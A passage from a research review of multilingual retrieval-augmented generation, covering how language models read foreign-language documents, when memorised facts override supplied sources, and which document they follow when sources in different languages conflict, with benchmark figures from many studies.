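A related comparison hints that familiarity with an article makes up for some of the difficulty. The loss was 0.076 for articles published before a model's training cutoff and 0.086 for later ones. The difference is small and could almost be zero, but it is in the direction one would expect if models sometimes filled gaps in their reading with remembered information, which would raise the score when it agreed with the article.

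To see what kinds of errors the models made, da Silva and Eicher had two LLM judges classify the answers to 2,000 questions, each answered once from an English article and once from one in another language. They chose many cases in which the score had dropped, so the counts don't show how often these errors occur in ordinary use. According to the main judge, 246 answers that were correct with the English article became partial or left something out with the other article. Another 102 gained an unsupported addition, and 25 became contradictions.

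A model that has missed part of an article therefore seems more likely to give an incomplete answer than to add something false. Some of the unsupported additions and contradictions could come from prior intrusion, but these categories also include mistranslations, guesses and faulty inferences. The judges had no record of what each model remembered, so they couldn't tell which errors came from prior intrusion.

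With Fon articles, 11.6% of answers were unsupported additions and 5.0% were contradictions, compared with 7.0% and 1.5% across all 16 languages. Fidelity drift would produce this kind of increase. However, the Fon figures come from just over a hundred answers, and human raters agreed with the main judge's labels only 47.5% of the time.

### Harder questions and mixed languages

XRAG, a benchmark that Liu and colleagues built from news articles, sets a harder task. The model receives eight articles and has to combine facts from two of them while ignoring the other six. Human readers who saw only the two relevant articles, in English, answered 85% of a sample correctly. GPT-4o scored 75.4% with only the two relevant articles in English, and 62.4% with the six distracting articles included.

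The researchers then kept all eight articles in English but asked the questions in German, Spanish, Chinese and Arabic and expected answers in those languages. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by about 7 points, to an average of 55.5%. The distracting articles had lowered it by roughly twice as much.

Other 2024 models also lost accuracy. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 42.8% to 38.4%, and Mistral-large from 43.3% to 31.4%. GPT-4o wrote the original questions and was one of the three judges, so its lead may be exaggerated.

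A reply in the wrong language counted as an error even if every fact in it was right. GPT-4o and Command-R+ replied in the wrong language least often and Mistral-large most often, so Mistral-large's 18.9% accuracy on Arabic questions may reflect wrong-language replies as much as poor reading. The researchers didn't sort the remaining errors into misreadings, failures to combine facts, and claims from memory.

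The mixed-language version included one relevant article and three distracting ones in English, and the same in the user's language. The table shows average accuracy over 1,200 questions, 300 for each of the four languages, as Liu and colleagues switched one part after another to English.

| Model | Original mixture | Question and answer in English | Relevant articles also in English | Everything in English |
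|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.58% | 58.25% | 61.16% | 61.58% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 44.00% | 44.42% | 46.17% | 47.83% |
| Mistral-large | 37.67% | 39.00% | 44.00% | 45.25% |
| Command-R+ | 37.17% | 39.00% | 43.25% | 44.75% |

Putting the question and answer in English raised GPT-4o's score by less than a point, and translating the relevant articles into English as well raised it by almost three more. Translating the articles brought the largest improvement for every model in the table. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models struggled to reason over evidence in two languages, and that writing in another language wasn't the main difficulty.

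The second half of that conclusion is better supported than the first. Switching a German question to English removes the need to write German, but the question then matches the English articles instead of the German ones. The loss from this new mismatch could hide a gain from easier writing. For the Spanish questions, all four models did worse after the switch, by between 2 and 6 points. Translating the relevant articles then removed their mismatch with the question, which is a good reason to expect accuracy to rise.

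### When reading across languages works

Other tests suggest that models have little trouble with a passage in another language. Goldman and colleagues gave Gemini 2.0 Flash increasing amounts of help with the Wikipedia questions. They counted an answer as a success only if the model was correct in both the article's language and the question's language.

With no help, the model succeeded 34.5% of the time. Naming the language the information was available in raised this to 41.4%, and adding the article's title raised it to 47.4%. When the researchers supplied the relevant text in its original language, the success rate reached 94.3%. For these questions, the model was much worse at recalling a fact across languages than at reading it in a supplied text.

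The result is for one model, which also acted as the judge. Each question asked for a single fact from the first ten sentences of an article, and the languages were all fairly well resourced, including Japanese, Hindi and Hebrew. The text also never contradicted a fact the model had learned, so the model never had to choose between the text and what it had learned.

Gao, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLMs' Cross-Lingual Context Retrieval*, tested more than 40 models on short English passages with questions in 11 other languages. The models had to copy their answers from the passage, so only the question was in a different language. On a 0-to-100 scale for word overlap, GPT-4o scored 83.29 with English questions and 78.76 with questions in the other languages. It scored lower still, 75.68, when the passage, question and answer were all in the same non-English language.

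Training Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, to follow instructions closed most of the gap between its scores on English and foreign-language questions. The basic version scored 75.97 with English questions and 49.01 with foreign-language ones, while the version trained to follow instructions scored 77.89 and 72.13.

Gao and colleagues also estimated which sentence of the passage most influenced the answer, by altering parts of the text and seeing how the output changed. For the instruction-trained Llama, that sentence contained the right answer in 93.75% of English questions and 86.66% of those in other languages. The model had usually located the evidence, sometimes even when its final answer lost points.

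Gao and colleagues' analysis of Llama's internal calculations suggests that the model first works out the question in a form largely independent of language, then retrieves the answer. A language model processes text through a series of layers, each of which transforms the numbers from the one before. Llama's representations of the same question in different languages were most alike about a third of the way through. The question's influence was mostly over by then or soon after, while the passage continued to contribute in later layers. In the basic model, the similarity between languages dropped sharply in the last few layers, and instruction training reduced that drop.

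These good results don't necessarily conflict with XRAG. GPT-4o lost about 5% of its score on the short passages and 11% on XRAG, where it had to combine facts and write the answer in another language. Small reading errors accumulate when an answer depends on several facts. If a model reads each fact correctly 97% of the time in English and 94% in another language, the gap on a question about one fact is 3 points. If the question requires four facts and the errors are independent, the model reads all four correctly 89% of the time in English (0.97⁴) and 78% in the other language (0.94⁴), a gap of about 10 points.

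Difficulty can't explain everything, since the largest gaps in the comprehension-gap study were for simple facts. Scoring probably accounts for some of the disagreement, because Goldman and colleagues used a judge that could accept a correct answer in different words, while da Silva and Eicher measured word overlap. The choice of languages also matters. None of the 12 languages in ECLEKTIC is as poorly resourced as Fon or Aymara, where an article added almost nothing to the score.

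When someone asks in Bengali about the English ferry notice, the search is therefore the more likely point of failure. The notice is short, the answer is a single stated time, and models read English best. But if a harbour office in Benin posts its notice only in Fon, a model may understand too little of it to extract the new 07:40 departure time, even when the search finds the notice.

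## When the model's memory contradicts the source

Even if the search finds the English notice and the model correctly reads that the ferry leaves at 07:40, the model could still answer 08:00 because it learned that time in training. Most research on this failure has used English documents and questions, and the early results seemed to contradict each other.

### Swapped names and fluent passages

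In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) took passages that answered a question and replaced the answer with another name, date or number. In one altered passage, the United States declared war on Taiwan in April 1917. When asked whom the US fought in the First World War, the model still answered Germany.

They counted only questions that a model had answered correctly from the unaltered passage, and calculated a memorization ratio:

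memorization ratio = original answers / (original answers + substitute answers)

The researchers took models from Google's T5 family and trained them further on sets of questions. Among answers that matched one of the two names, a model trained on questions people had typed into Google gave the original up to 20% of the time, and one trained on questions about news articles gave it up to 75% of the time. Many other answers matched neither name.

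Much of this memory came from the extra training. For the model trained on the Google questions, the ratio was 27.1% on new questions whose answers had appeared in that training and 1.5% on those whose answers hadn't. On questions close to the training set, the ratio rose from under 15% to 50% or more as the models grew from 60 million to 11 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). When Longpre and colleagues added altered passages to the training, the 27.1% ratio fell to 1.9%.

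Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, suspected that the altered passages were unconvincing. They asked eight models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, to answer questions and give some background without any document. They then contradicted each answer in two ways. First, they swapped a name, as Longpre and colleagues had done, producing sentences such as "London, USA's capital, has the Washington Monument". Given this sentence, ChatGPT still answered Washington D.C. Second, they had ChatGPT write a new passage supporting the false answer throughout. One passage described Néma as the capital of the Kingdom of France, with a royal palace and museums.

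The models often answered from memory when given passages with swapped names, but mostly followed the fluent passages. When the input contained only two passages that contradicted the model's memory, the memorization ratio on questions about names was 3.7% for ChatGPT, 8.9% for GPT-4 and 15.8% for Google's PaLM 2. When one passage supported the model's memory and one contradicted it, GPT-4's ratio was 65.4%. A model therefore seems more likely to answer from memory when something in its input supports that answer, even if it is only a leftover mention of the Washington Monument.

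Jeripity Venkata (2026) argues in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* that studies have reached conflicting results because they tested three different situations. In the first, the model is given a single document, and the document's coherence matters most. In the second, the model can also choose its own answer, and the result depends on how well it has learned the fact. In the third, the instructions specify which source to rely on, and this outweighs everything else.

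The experiments used 450 questions and five recent models. Each document was one false sentence, such as one naming the wrong director of a film. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the false sentence 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. If the model had given its own answer earlier in the conversation, the rates fell to 85.1% and 84.0%. In that case, GPT-5.5 followed the false sentence on 94.6% of obscure facts but only 71.0% of well-known ones. In a smaller test with 100 questions, all five models followed the false sentence every time when told to use only the document. When told to rely on their own knowledge, they followed it between 6% and 71% of the time.

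This is good evidence for the second and third situations. It is weaker evidence for the claim about coherence, because Jeripity Venkata used only bare sentences and never compared them with less coherent passages. Xie and colleagues provide the support for that claim, having tested both kinds of passage on the same models. Jeripity Venkata also attributes a single figure of 47% to Longpre and colleagues, which is hard to reconcile with their separate results of up to 20% and up to 75%.

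The ferry notice is coherent and the only document the model has. Going by these results, a 2026 model that gets both the notice and the question in English will almost always answer 07:40, especially if its instructions forbid using anything but the notice. Asking the question in Bengali changes how well the model understands the notice and what it remembers.

### What a model remembers depends on the language

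CLEAR, the test in *When Abundance Conceals Weakness*, includes 898 questions about people, places and works, such as who directed a film. Six models answered them in ten languages without being given a document. On average, the models were right 47% of the time in English, 39% in Afrikaans, 31% in Swahili, 28% in Chinese and Japanese, and 21% in Bengali.

Far more training text exists in Chinese than in Swahili, yet the models did slightly better in Swahili. A likely reason is that Swahili uses the Latin alphabet. Many of the answers are names normally written in Latin letters, which can be repeated unchanged in Swahili but have to be converted into characters in Chinese. Some of what looks like missing knowledge in Chinese may therefore be difficulty writing the name.

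In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) studied how much knowledge passes from one language to another by controlling what a model could learn in each. They continued training a small English-trained model on Persian text. For one version, they first deleted every Persian sentence that mentioned any of 437 chosen subjects, such as Albert Einstein. They then tested 500 facts about these subjects, offering four plausible wrong options alongside each right answer, so guessing would score 20%.

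| Persian text used in training | Correct in English | Correct in Persian |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2% | 26.0% |
| All of it | 52.6% | 46.6% |
| Sentences about the subjects deleted | 51.6% | 32.4% |
| A similar amount of unrelated text deleted | 54.2% | 47.2% |

The baseline model, which had no Persian training, scored 26.0%. Training on all the Persian text added 20.6 points, but leaving out the sentences about the subjects removed 14.2 of those points. Deleting unrelated text didn't lower the score, so the loss didn't come from having less text. The model had learned most of what it could recall in Persian from Persian text.

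Facts that were common in English transferred best. Of the facts the model knew in English, it also got 41.5% right in Persian when the subject was internationally known, but only 25.0%, no better than the baseline, when the subject was from Iran or the wider Persian-speaking world. These regional subjects had a median of 284 mentions in the English text, compared with 196,000 for the internationally known ones. The model had only 572 million parameters, though, and English and Persian share neither a script nor much vocabulary, so more facts may transfer in larger models or between more similar languages.

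A fact that a model can't recall in one language may still be stored in its weights. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) reports that searching for an answer through several languages improved recall in every model tested. A model that can't recall the ferry time in Bengali might still produce 08:00 if something leads it to the English version of the fact.

### Two opposed predictions

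For the Bengali-speaking passenger, poor reading and poor memory should have opposite effects. Let *m* be the share of questions for which the model remembers an old answer in the language of its reply, and *r* the chance that it reads the new answer correctly. Let *s* be the chance that it gives the old answer even so, and *f* the chance that it gives the old answer after failing to read the new one. The prior intrusion rate is then

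intrusion rate = m × [r × s + (1 − r) × f]

A foreign-language notice lowers *r*, which raises the intrusion rate if the model is more likely to use its memory when it can't read the notice than when it can. Replying in a language in which the model remembers less lowers *m* and therefore the rate. It may also lower *s*, since the models in Jeripity Venkata's experiments abandoned obscure facts more easily than famous ones.

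The next table uses invented rates, with the model giving the old answer 10% of the time when it has read the new one and 50% of the time when it hasn't.

| Notice | Answer | Old answer remembered (*m*) | Notice read correctly (*r*) | Intrusion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 80% | 98% | 8.6% |
| English | Bengali | 40% | 90% | 5.6% |
| Bengali | Bengali | 40% | 95% | 4.8% |

For the Bengali speaker, an English notice raises the intrusion rate from 4.8% to 5.6%, an increase that is fidelity drift. But researchers who gave everyone the English notice would find fewer intrusions in Bengali than in English, and might conclude that a language mismatch makes answers more faithful.

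The English notice could also raise *m*, which would add to the drift. It names the ferry in English, and the name may trigger an English memory that the Bengali question alone would not have triggered.

One experiment suggests that models rely more on the text in front of them when they can recall less. In *The Reliance Hypothesis*, Resck, Sun and colleagues (2026) replaced one word in a model's written reasoning with its opposite and checked whether the model became less sure of its original answer. On questions that depend on knowledge, this happened for 4% of answers in English and 35% in Yoruba, a low-resource language of West Africa. The text was the model's own reasoning, in the same language as the question, so the experiment doesn't show how models would treat a document in another language.

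### What CLEAR measured

CLEAR is the closest available test of these predictions. Besides the 898 questions about names, it has 1,000 true-or-false questions that require some reasoning, similar to "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" The six models were GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.1 8B, Aya Expanse 8B and two sizes of Qwen3. The researchers switched off any step-by-step reasoning to see how the models immediately react to a contradiction.

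They set the models four tasks:

1. Answer from memory in each language.
2. Answer with one contradicting passage in the same language as the question.
3. Answer with one passage in a different language.
4. Answer with two passages, in two languages, that contradict each other.

The prompt asked for an answer "based on the provided Context" but didn't forbid the use of memory.

Two rates describe the outcomes with a single passage. In these formulas, the bar means "given that":

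stubborn rate = P(answer is true | remembered answer is true, passage contradicts it)

persuasion rate = P(answer is true | remembered answer is false, passage supports the truth)

If a model has learned that Christopher Nolan directed a film and the passage names someone else, the stubborn answer is Nolan, which is true but unfaithful to the passage. *When Abundance Conceals Weakness* treats a high stubborn rate as resistance to misinformation, but for a service that promises answers from its documents, the rate should be close to zero.

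The persuasion rate measures cases closer to the ferry example, where the notice is right and the memory is wrong. When persuasion fails, the model may have kept its false memory, misread the passage or made some other error. The failure rate is therefore an upper limit on the rate of prior intrusion in such cases.

The table shows same-language results for the questions about names, averaged over the six models. The fourth column is the product of each model's first two rates, calculated before averaging. It estimates how often a true memory would replace the passage's claim if every question came with a contradicting passage.

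| Language | Correct from memory | Stubborn rate | Stubborn answers as a share of all questions | Persuasion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 46.8% | 13.7% | 6.3% | 81.3% |
| German | 43.6% | 13.4% | 5.6% | 81.0% |
| French | 42.7% | 12.8% | 5.3% | 80.5% |
| Afrikaans | 39.1% | 10.7% | 4.2% | 83.2% |
| Turkish | 36.1% | 13.2% | 4.7% | 81.5% |
| Swahili | 31.0% | 11.1% | 3.4% | 77.7% |
| Icelandic | 30.7% | 14.3% | 4.1% | 79.3% |
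| Chinese | 28.2% | 16.4% | 4.4% | 83.0% |
| Japanese | 27.6% | 15.3% | 3.9% | 82.4% |
| Bengali | 21.1% | 12.4% | 2.6% | 78.5% |

The average stubborn rate was 13.4%. It varied fairly little between languages because it covers only facts the model remembers correctly in the language concerned. Across all questions, stubborn answers were more than twice as common in English as in Bengali, mainly because the models knew more in English, which is the effect the second prediction describes. These figures leave out false memories, which may be more common in Bengali.

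On the true-or-false questions, the average stubborn rate was 28.4%, about twice as high. *When Abundance Conceals Weakness* concludes that models are more likely to stick with their memory when a question involves reasoning. Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025) similarly report in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?* that models often relied on memory alone when a problem required several steps and one premise contradicted that memory.

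Guessing between "true" and "false" could also produce much of the gap. If the models guessed on 30% of the questions, half of those guesses would match their memory. That would add 15 points to the stubborn rate, which is the whole difference between the two sets. Some results do look like guesses. On these questions in Icelandic, Llama's stubborn rate was 47.2%, and without a passage it got 47.0% right, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing.

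These figures probably overstate the problem for the strongest current systems. The models date from 2024 and 2025, several are small, and the researchers disabled their reasoning. In Jeripity Venkata's experiments, the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 almost always followed a lone English sentence, though Llama 4 Maverick did so only about 85% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the one model in both studies, followed it 97.6% of the time, so different passages and prompts probably explain part of the gap between the studies' results.

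### Script, training volume and the question's language

*When Abundance Conceals Weakness* emphasises three explanations for the differences between languages: a shared script for names, the amount of training text for reasoning, and, when passages conflict, what the question's language leads the model to recall.

Across the ten languages in the table, how much the models knew was almost unrelated to their stubborn rate for names (a correlation of about −0.2). For example, the models recalled more names in Afrikaans than in Chinese, but their stubborn rate was low in Afrikaans and high in Chinese. These results don't fit well with the paper's interpretation that the high rates in Chinese and Japanese are a sign of confident memory and the low rate in Afrikaans is a sign of weak memory.

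Alternatively, the names a model can recall in Chinese may be mostly famous ones, and famous facts may be harder to override. This doesn't fit the Bengali results, where the models recalled even fewer names but had a lower stubborn rate than average. The differences may also be partly noise. Aya Expanse 8B recalled only about 91 of the answers in Bengali, so its stubborn rate of 8.8% represents about eight answers. GPT-4o-mini's rates ranged only from 9.2% in Afrikaans to 13.3% in Bengali and Chinese.

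The explanation based on training volume also fits the results poorly. On the reasoning questions, the stubborn rate was above 30% in English and German, as the explanation predicts. But it was also 30.5% in Icelandic and 29.7% in Afrikaans, which have far less text, and only 26.0% in Japanese, which has a great deal. The paper is also inconsistent about which languages have abundant text. It classifies Bengali as lower-resource when discussing stubbornness but as high-resource, alongside Chinese and Japanese, when discussing persuasion.

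The same-language persuasion rates don't show that low-resource languages written in Latin letters are the most effective at correcting false memories about names. Swahili had the lowest rate, at 77.7%, and Icelandic was also below average, while Chinese and Japanese were above it. The claim is more plausible when the source and answer are in different languages, because a model answering in Swahili can copy a name from an English passage, while one answering in Bengali has to convert it to Bengali script.

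Part of the paper's case rests on subtracting each language's persuasion rate for reasoning questions from its rate for names. This difference can be misleading, as in the results for Aya Expanse 8B. With Swahili passages, the model corrected 70.3% of its false memories about names and 66.5% of those on reasoning questions, a positive difference that the paper interprets as strength in names. With Chinese passages, the rates were 85.5% and 93.3%, so the difference was negative even though the model corrected far more of its false memories about names than it did with Swahili passages.

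The third explanation has better support. In the task with two conflicting passages, the researchers grouped the questions by whether the model's memory was right in both languages, one or neither. When the question was in the language of the true passage, GPT-4o-mini answered 66.4% of the questions about names correctly if its memory was right only in the question's language, and 59.5% if it was right only in the other language. All six models showed a difference in this direction on both sets of questions, ranging from 1.7 to 15.8 points. When the question was in the language of the false passage, a correct memory in the question's language still helped more than one in the other language in ten of the twelve comparisons.

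How to read these results depends on what the groups are, and the paper defines them in two ways. In the discussion, they are states of the model's memory, but in the caption of the results table, they are based on whether each of the two passages is true or false. The discussion's definition is more plausible because the task always pairs a true passage with a false one, so no group should have two false passages. GPT-4o-mini also answered 50.1% of the questions about names correctly in that group, which would be hard to do from two false passages.

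If so, the memory most likely to compete with a document is the one in the language of the question, such as whatever the model recalls in Bengali about the Bengali passenger's ferry. But the scores measure correct answers, so they can't show how often the model relied on memory instead of the passage.

### Contradicting memory with a foreign-language document

CLEAR's third task, which pairs each question with a single passage in a different language, is the one that bears directly on fidelity drift. *When Abundance Conceals Weakness* reports the results only as coloured grids in an appendix, for four of the six models. The only overall finding it draws from the grids is that both rates were higher on the reasoning questions than on the questions about names. It doesn't tabulate the cross-language stubborn rates or compare them with the same-language rates, so it gives no estimate of whether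 a language mismatch increases prior intrusion, though the experiment could have measured this.

A related study, *BMIKE-53* (Nie, Shao and colleagues, 2024), gave two small Llama models a new fact in English and asked about it in 52 other languages. One of its three data sets consists of false facts, which should contradict what the models learned in training. On that set, Llama 3.1 8B scored 63.0 out of 100 for word overlap with the answer implied by the new fact. Adding one worked example to the prompt raised the score to 71.9. Scores on these direct questions had no significant relationship with how similar a language was to English.

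The models did much worse when they had to draw a further inference from the false fact. Llama 3.1 8B scored 11.2 on such questions without examples and 41.2 with eight well-chosen ones. Yamin and colleagues report similar results. These findings suggest that asking which bus connects with the new ferry is riskier than asking about the ferry itself.

Nie and colleagues didn't count how often the models gave the remembered answer, so their scores can't be converted into an intrusion rate. Among the errors, they found that models often replied in English, especially when the question was in a non-Latin script. Many of these replies contained the new fact. They are examples of language drift rather than prior intrusion, because the model followed the document but answered in the wrong language.

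In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) had nine open models turn lists of facts about Czech and Slovak subjects into sentences. The models wrote in English, Czech, Slovak and Upper Sorbian, a language with about 25,000 speakers. Some of the facts were true, some were false and some involved invented names. An LLM judge scored each text for faithfulness from 1 to 5.

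In some cases, a model clearly used what it had memorized instead of the input. One input dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013, but Llama 4 Scout wrote 1620, the true year. Such cases hardly affected the average scores, which were 4.49 for true facts, 4.46 for invented ones and 4.44 for false ones. Telling the models to treat every fact as authoritative made almost no difference.

Even that small gap may not be real. Compared with human graders, the judge scored true facts 0.35 points too high and false ones 0.16 points too high, a bias almost four times the size of the gap. A second judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro, put the gap at 0.177, but its scores matched the human grades less closely. On the other hand, the test may have understated the effect of memory. When Kochelka and colleagues asked the models to identify each input as true, false or invented, the best model was right 54.2% of the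 time, compared with about a third for guessing. Many of the false facts probably didn't contradict anything in the models' memory.

The language of the output mattered far more. Average faithfulness was 4.87 in English and 3.46 in Upper Sorbian, although the largest models scored 4.85 in Upper Sorbian. The judge also marked down texts in the wrong language and facts copied without being turned into sentences, both common faults in the small models. Kochelka and colleagues combined all four languages when they compared true facts with false ones, so their averages can't show whether memory overrides the source more often when a model writes in a different language from its source.

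## When sources in different languages disagree

Suppose the harbour office also posts a Bengali notice, which gives 07:50 for the morning ferry, while the English notice gives 07:40. The search finds both notices, and the model tells the Bengali-speaking passenger 07:50.

The time comes from a supplied document and not from the model's memory of 08:00, so this isn't prior intrusion. A checker that looks for a passage to support each claim will pass the answer. But the answer contradicts the other notice, and the passenger never learns that the other notice exists. An English speaker who gets 07:40 is in the same position. No single time can agree with both notices, so a faithful reply would give both times and their sources, or choose one for a reason found in the notices, such as a later date.

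If the Bengali notice is an old one that gives 08:00, the model may also have learned that time in training, so a reply of 08:00 could come from the notice, from training or from both. To study how a model chooses between documents, researchers therefore need facts that the model didn't learn in training.

### The same question in two languages

WALDO, the test by Ki and colleagues, contains about 12,000 question-answer pairs based on such facts. The researchers looked for information added since 2020 to French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean or Bengali Wikipedia articles but missing from the English article on the same subject. About 0.3% of the edits passed their filters. A language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, wrote each question and answer in both languages, then added a contradictory version of the fact to a copy of the English article. After the researchers removed questions that a model might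 answer from memory, 968 pairs remained for GPT-5.5.

One question is when Ruud van Nistelrooy became interim manager of the football club Manchester United. The date is October 2024 in the Chinese article and September in the altered English one. A model receives both articles, in random order, with the question in either Chinese or English.

Agreement is the share of answers that match the original fact, in this case October. The effect of the question's language is the agreement gap:

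agreement gap = agreement with non-English questions − agreement with English questions

When the Korean and English articles conflicted, GPT-5.5 gave the original fact in 93% of its answers to Korean questions and 17% of its answers to English ones, a gap of 76 percentage points. A gap of zero wouldn't necessarily be good, since a model that always followed the English article would also have a gap of zero.

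The table shows each model's gap, averaged over the five languages. For the last column, the researchers swapped the two versions of the fact, putting the original in the English article and the false one in the other article.

| Model | English article lacks the fact | Articles conflict | Articles conflict, versions swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.9 | 69.0 | −65.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 12.1 | 52.8 | −52.9 |
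| Aya Expanse 8B | 18.2 | 52.3 | −45.1 |
| GPT-4o | 5.5 | 50.7 | −52.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.5 | 51.4 | −52.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2.0 | 48.3 | −50.1 |
| Grok 4.3 | 1.3 | 52.4 | −53.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.3 | 68.3 | −56.1 |

When only one article contained the fact, the five larger models, which Ki and colleagues class as closed, usually found it whatever the language of the question, but the three small open-weight models had gaps of 12 to 18 points between question languages. When the articles conflicted, every model had a large gap, averaging 55.7 points. Swapping the versions reversed the gap to an average of −53.5. The models mostly followed whichever article matched the language of the question, whether or not it contained the original fact.

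GPT-5.5 had almost no gap when one article lacked the fact, but the second-largest gap when the articles disagreed, so better reading evidently doesn't remove the preference. But comparisons between models are rough, because each model had its own set of questions.

Several checks support the main result. When both articles contained the same fact, the five larger models answered about equally well in either language, with gaps of less than one point. Their citations changed along with their answers. GPT-5.5 cited the non-English article for 89.9% of the non-English questions and 19.7% of the English ones. In tests on the three small models, neither the order of the articles nor the topic's connection to a particular culture explained the preference. The pattern also persisted when the researchers added four web pages to the two articles.

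But the test may exaggerate how often models in ordinary use pick one side without mentioning the disagreement. The prompt asked for a single sentence citing the most relevant document, which left little room to describe a conflict. The researchers also switched off step-by-step reasoning where they could. The inserted facts were designed to look plausible, whereas real pages that disagree often contain clues about which is right, such as a date or a correction.

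Without such clues, the language of the question still isn't evidence of when the ferry leaves, because speakers of every language take the same ferry. There is some reason to follow the document in the reader's language, though, since the harbour office may have written the Bengali notice specifically for Bengali speakers.

### A preference for English or for the question's language

Other studies report that models prefer English sources. If the questions are also in English, a preference for English and a preference for the question's language produce the same result.

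*Linguistic Nepotism* (Ki, Carpuat and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models still cite the right document when it is in a different language from the others. The test used 792 sentences from longer answers, each supported by one cited document. Six open-weight models received the question, the documents and a sentence up to the opening bracket of its citation, and had to supply the document's number. The researchers kept the other documents in English and translated the right one into eight languages in turn. Llama 3.3 70B gave the right number 85.9% of the time when that document was in English, 77.4% when it was in French and 67.3% when it was in Swahili. Across the six models, accuracy fell by an average of 8.8 percentage points for French and 23.9 for Swahili.

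These losses may not reflect a preference. A model had written the sentences from the English documents, so matching a sentence to its source was probably easier when the source was still in English.

In another experiment, each question came with one relevant and one irrelevant document. The models cited the relevant document less often when only that document was translated, and more often when only the irrelevant one was. *Linguistic Nepotism* concludes that language sometimes outweighs relevance. The same pattern could arise if the models have trouble recognising support in a foreign language. Either way, a reader may get a citation to an English page that doesn't support the sentence. Because the sentences were already written, the experiment can't show whether irrelevant documents would have changed what the models wrote.

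The study also included questions in the eight other languages and compared four ways of assigning languages to the right document and the rest. In 28 of 48 combinations of model and language, citations were most accurate when the right document was in the question's language and the others were in English. If the arrangements made no difference, each would come first in about 12. The models generally did worse when all the documents were in the question's language, so part of the advantage may come from the right document standing out.

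WALDO asked every question in both languages, so its citation data can separate a preference for the question's language from a general preference for English. When the articles conflicted, GPT-4o cited the English article for 37.7% of non-English questions and 82.9% of English questions, an average of 60.3%. A model that only matched the question's language would average about 50%, so GPT-4o had a strong preference for the question's language and a weaker one for English. GPT-5.5's figures were 10.1% and 80.3%, an average of 45.2%, so it had a stronger preference for the question's language and showed no sign of a general preference for English. The articles also differed in content, so these averages are only a rough guide.

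In *Faux Polyglot*, Sharma, Murray and Xiao (2024) wrote documents about an invented festival and an invented war, so that models couldn't answer from memory, and gave the models two accounts in different languages. On average, the models took 42% of their answers from the document in the question's language and 29.6% from the other. Only 8.55% of the answers contained information from both. When neither document was in the question's language, the models tended to favour the one in the higher-resource language.

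By this pattern, a model asked a question in Bengali would tend to follow a Bengali notice over an English one. If the only notices were in English and Swahili, it would tend to follow the English one.

These models date from 2023 and 2024, and WALDO doesn't test what newer models do when neither document matches the question's language.

### Preferences in the search

A search can favour some languages before the answering model sees any documents. Park and Lee (2025), in *Investigating Language Preference of Multilingual RAG Systems*, translated retrieved passages into a chosen language and measured how far they rose in the ranking. They divided the total rise by the greatest possible rise. For example, a passage that moves from 20th place to 5th rises 15 of a possible 19 places, or 79%.

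With French questions and the embedding model BGE-M3, passages scored 47.2% when translated into English, 43.2% when translated into French and 33.3% when translated into Korean. The search seemed to favour English even over French, the language of the questions.

A later study, *Enhancing Multilingual RAG Systems with Debiased Language Preference-Guided Query Fusion* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026), attributes much of this to the test questions. English Wikipedia contained the evidence for 73% of them, while none of the six other editions listed had it for more than 1.4%. A search that returned many English pages was therefore returning the pages most likely to contain the answers. For Korean questions, adjusting statistically for this and related factors lowered the score of English passages from 44.4 to 37.7 and raised that of Korean passages from 42.2 to 43.4.

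Park and colleagues conclude that what remains is mainly a preference for passages in the question's language, but their results vary by language. Passages in the question's language came first for English, Chinese, Japanese and Portuguese questions, while English passages still came first for French, Italian and Spanish questions.

Re-rankers can also favor documents in certain languages. *All Languages Matter* (2026) reports that with one widely used re-ranker, about 60% of the selected documents were in English or the question's language. If the re-ranker discards a document in a third language that contradicts the others, the answering model can't report the disagreement.

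Park and Lee also looked for preferences in the answers, by having models answer the same question in eight languages from the same passages. Answers in languages that use the Latin alphabet were more alike, which Park and Lee interpret as a preference for those languages. They found that the question's language had only a small effect. But similar answers in French and Spanish don't show which passage a model followed, so the small effect here doesn't contradict the large one in WALDO.

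### Changing which document a model follows

Language models contain many attention heads, components that determine how strongly each part of the text influences the processing of other parts. Some heads matter much more for one language than for others. Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) identified these heads in *Focusing on Language* by estimating how much worse a model would predict Wikipedia text in a given language without each head.

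They then gave three small models contradictory descriptions of one person. In one example, Alice was a scientist according to a Chinese text and a teacher according to a Hindi text, and the question was in English. The model answered "teacher". When the researchers strengthened the heads for Chinese or weakened those for Hindi, it answered "scientist".

Overall, the models initially favoured the second text, probably because it was closer to the question. Strengthening the heads for the first text's language, or switching off those for the second's, made the models choose the first text about 10 points more often and the second about 12 points less often. These heads affect which text a model follows, but someone still has to decide which language's heads to strengthen.

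Ki and colleagues used a similar method to reduce query-language preference in the three small models from WALDO. They looked for heads that favoured the non-English article's answer when the question was in that article's language, and the English article's answer when the question was in English. Switching off the eight highest-scoring heads in each model reduced the agreement gap of about 60 points by an average of 4.8. Switching off eight random heads reduced it by 1.3 or 2.1 points, depending on the method. Most of the preference therefore seems to depend on other parts of the model.

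Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on a narrower task, worked far better. The researchers added a small number of parameters to each model and trained them to make the original fact a more likely answer to English questions. A second version also made the false answer less likely.

| Model | Gap before | Eight heads switched off | First version of training | Second version of training |
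|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.0 | 56.3 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 59.0 | 54.3 | 4.3 | 1.4 |
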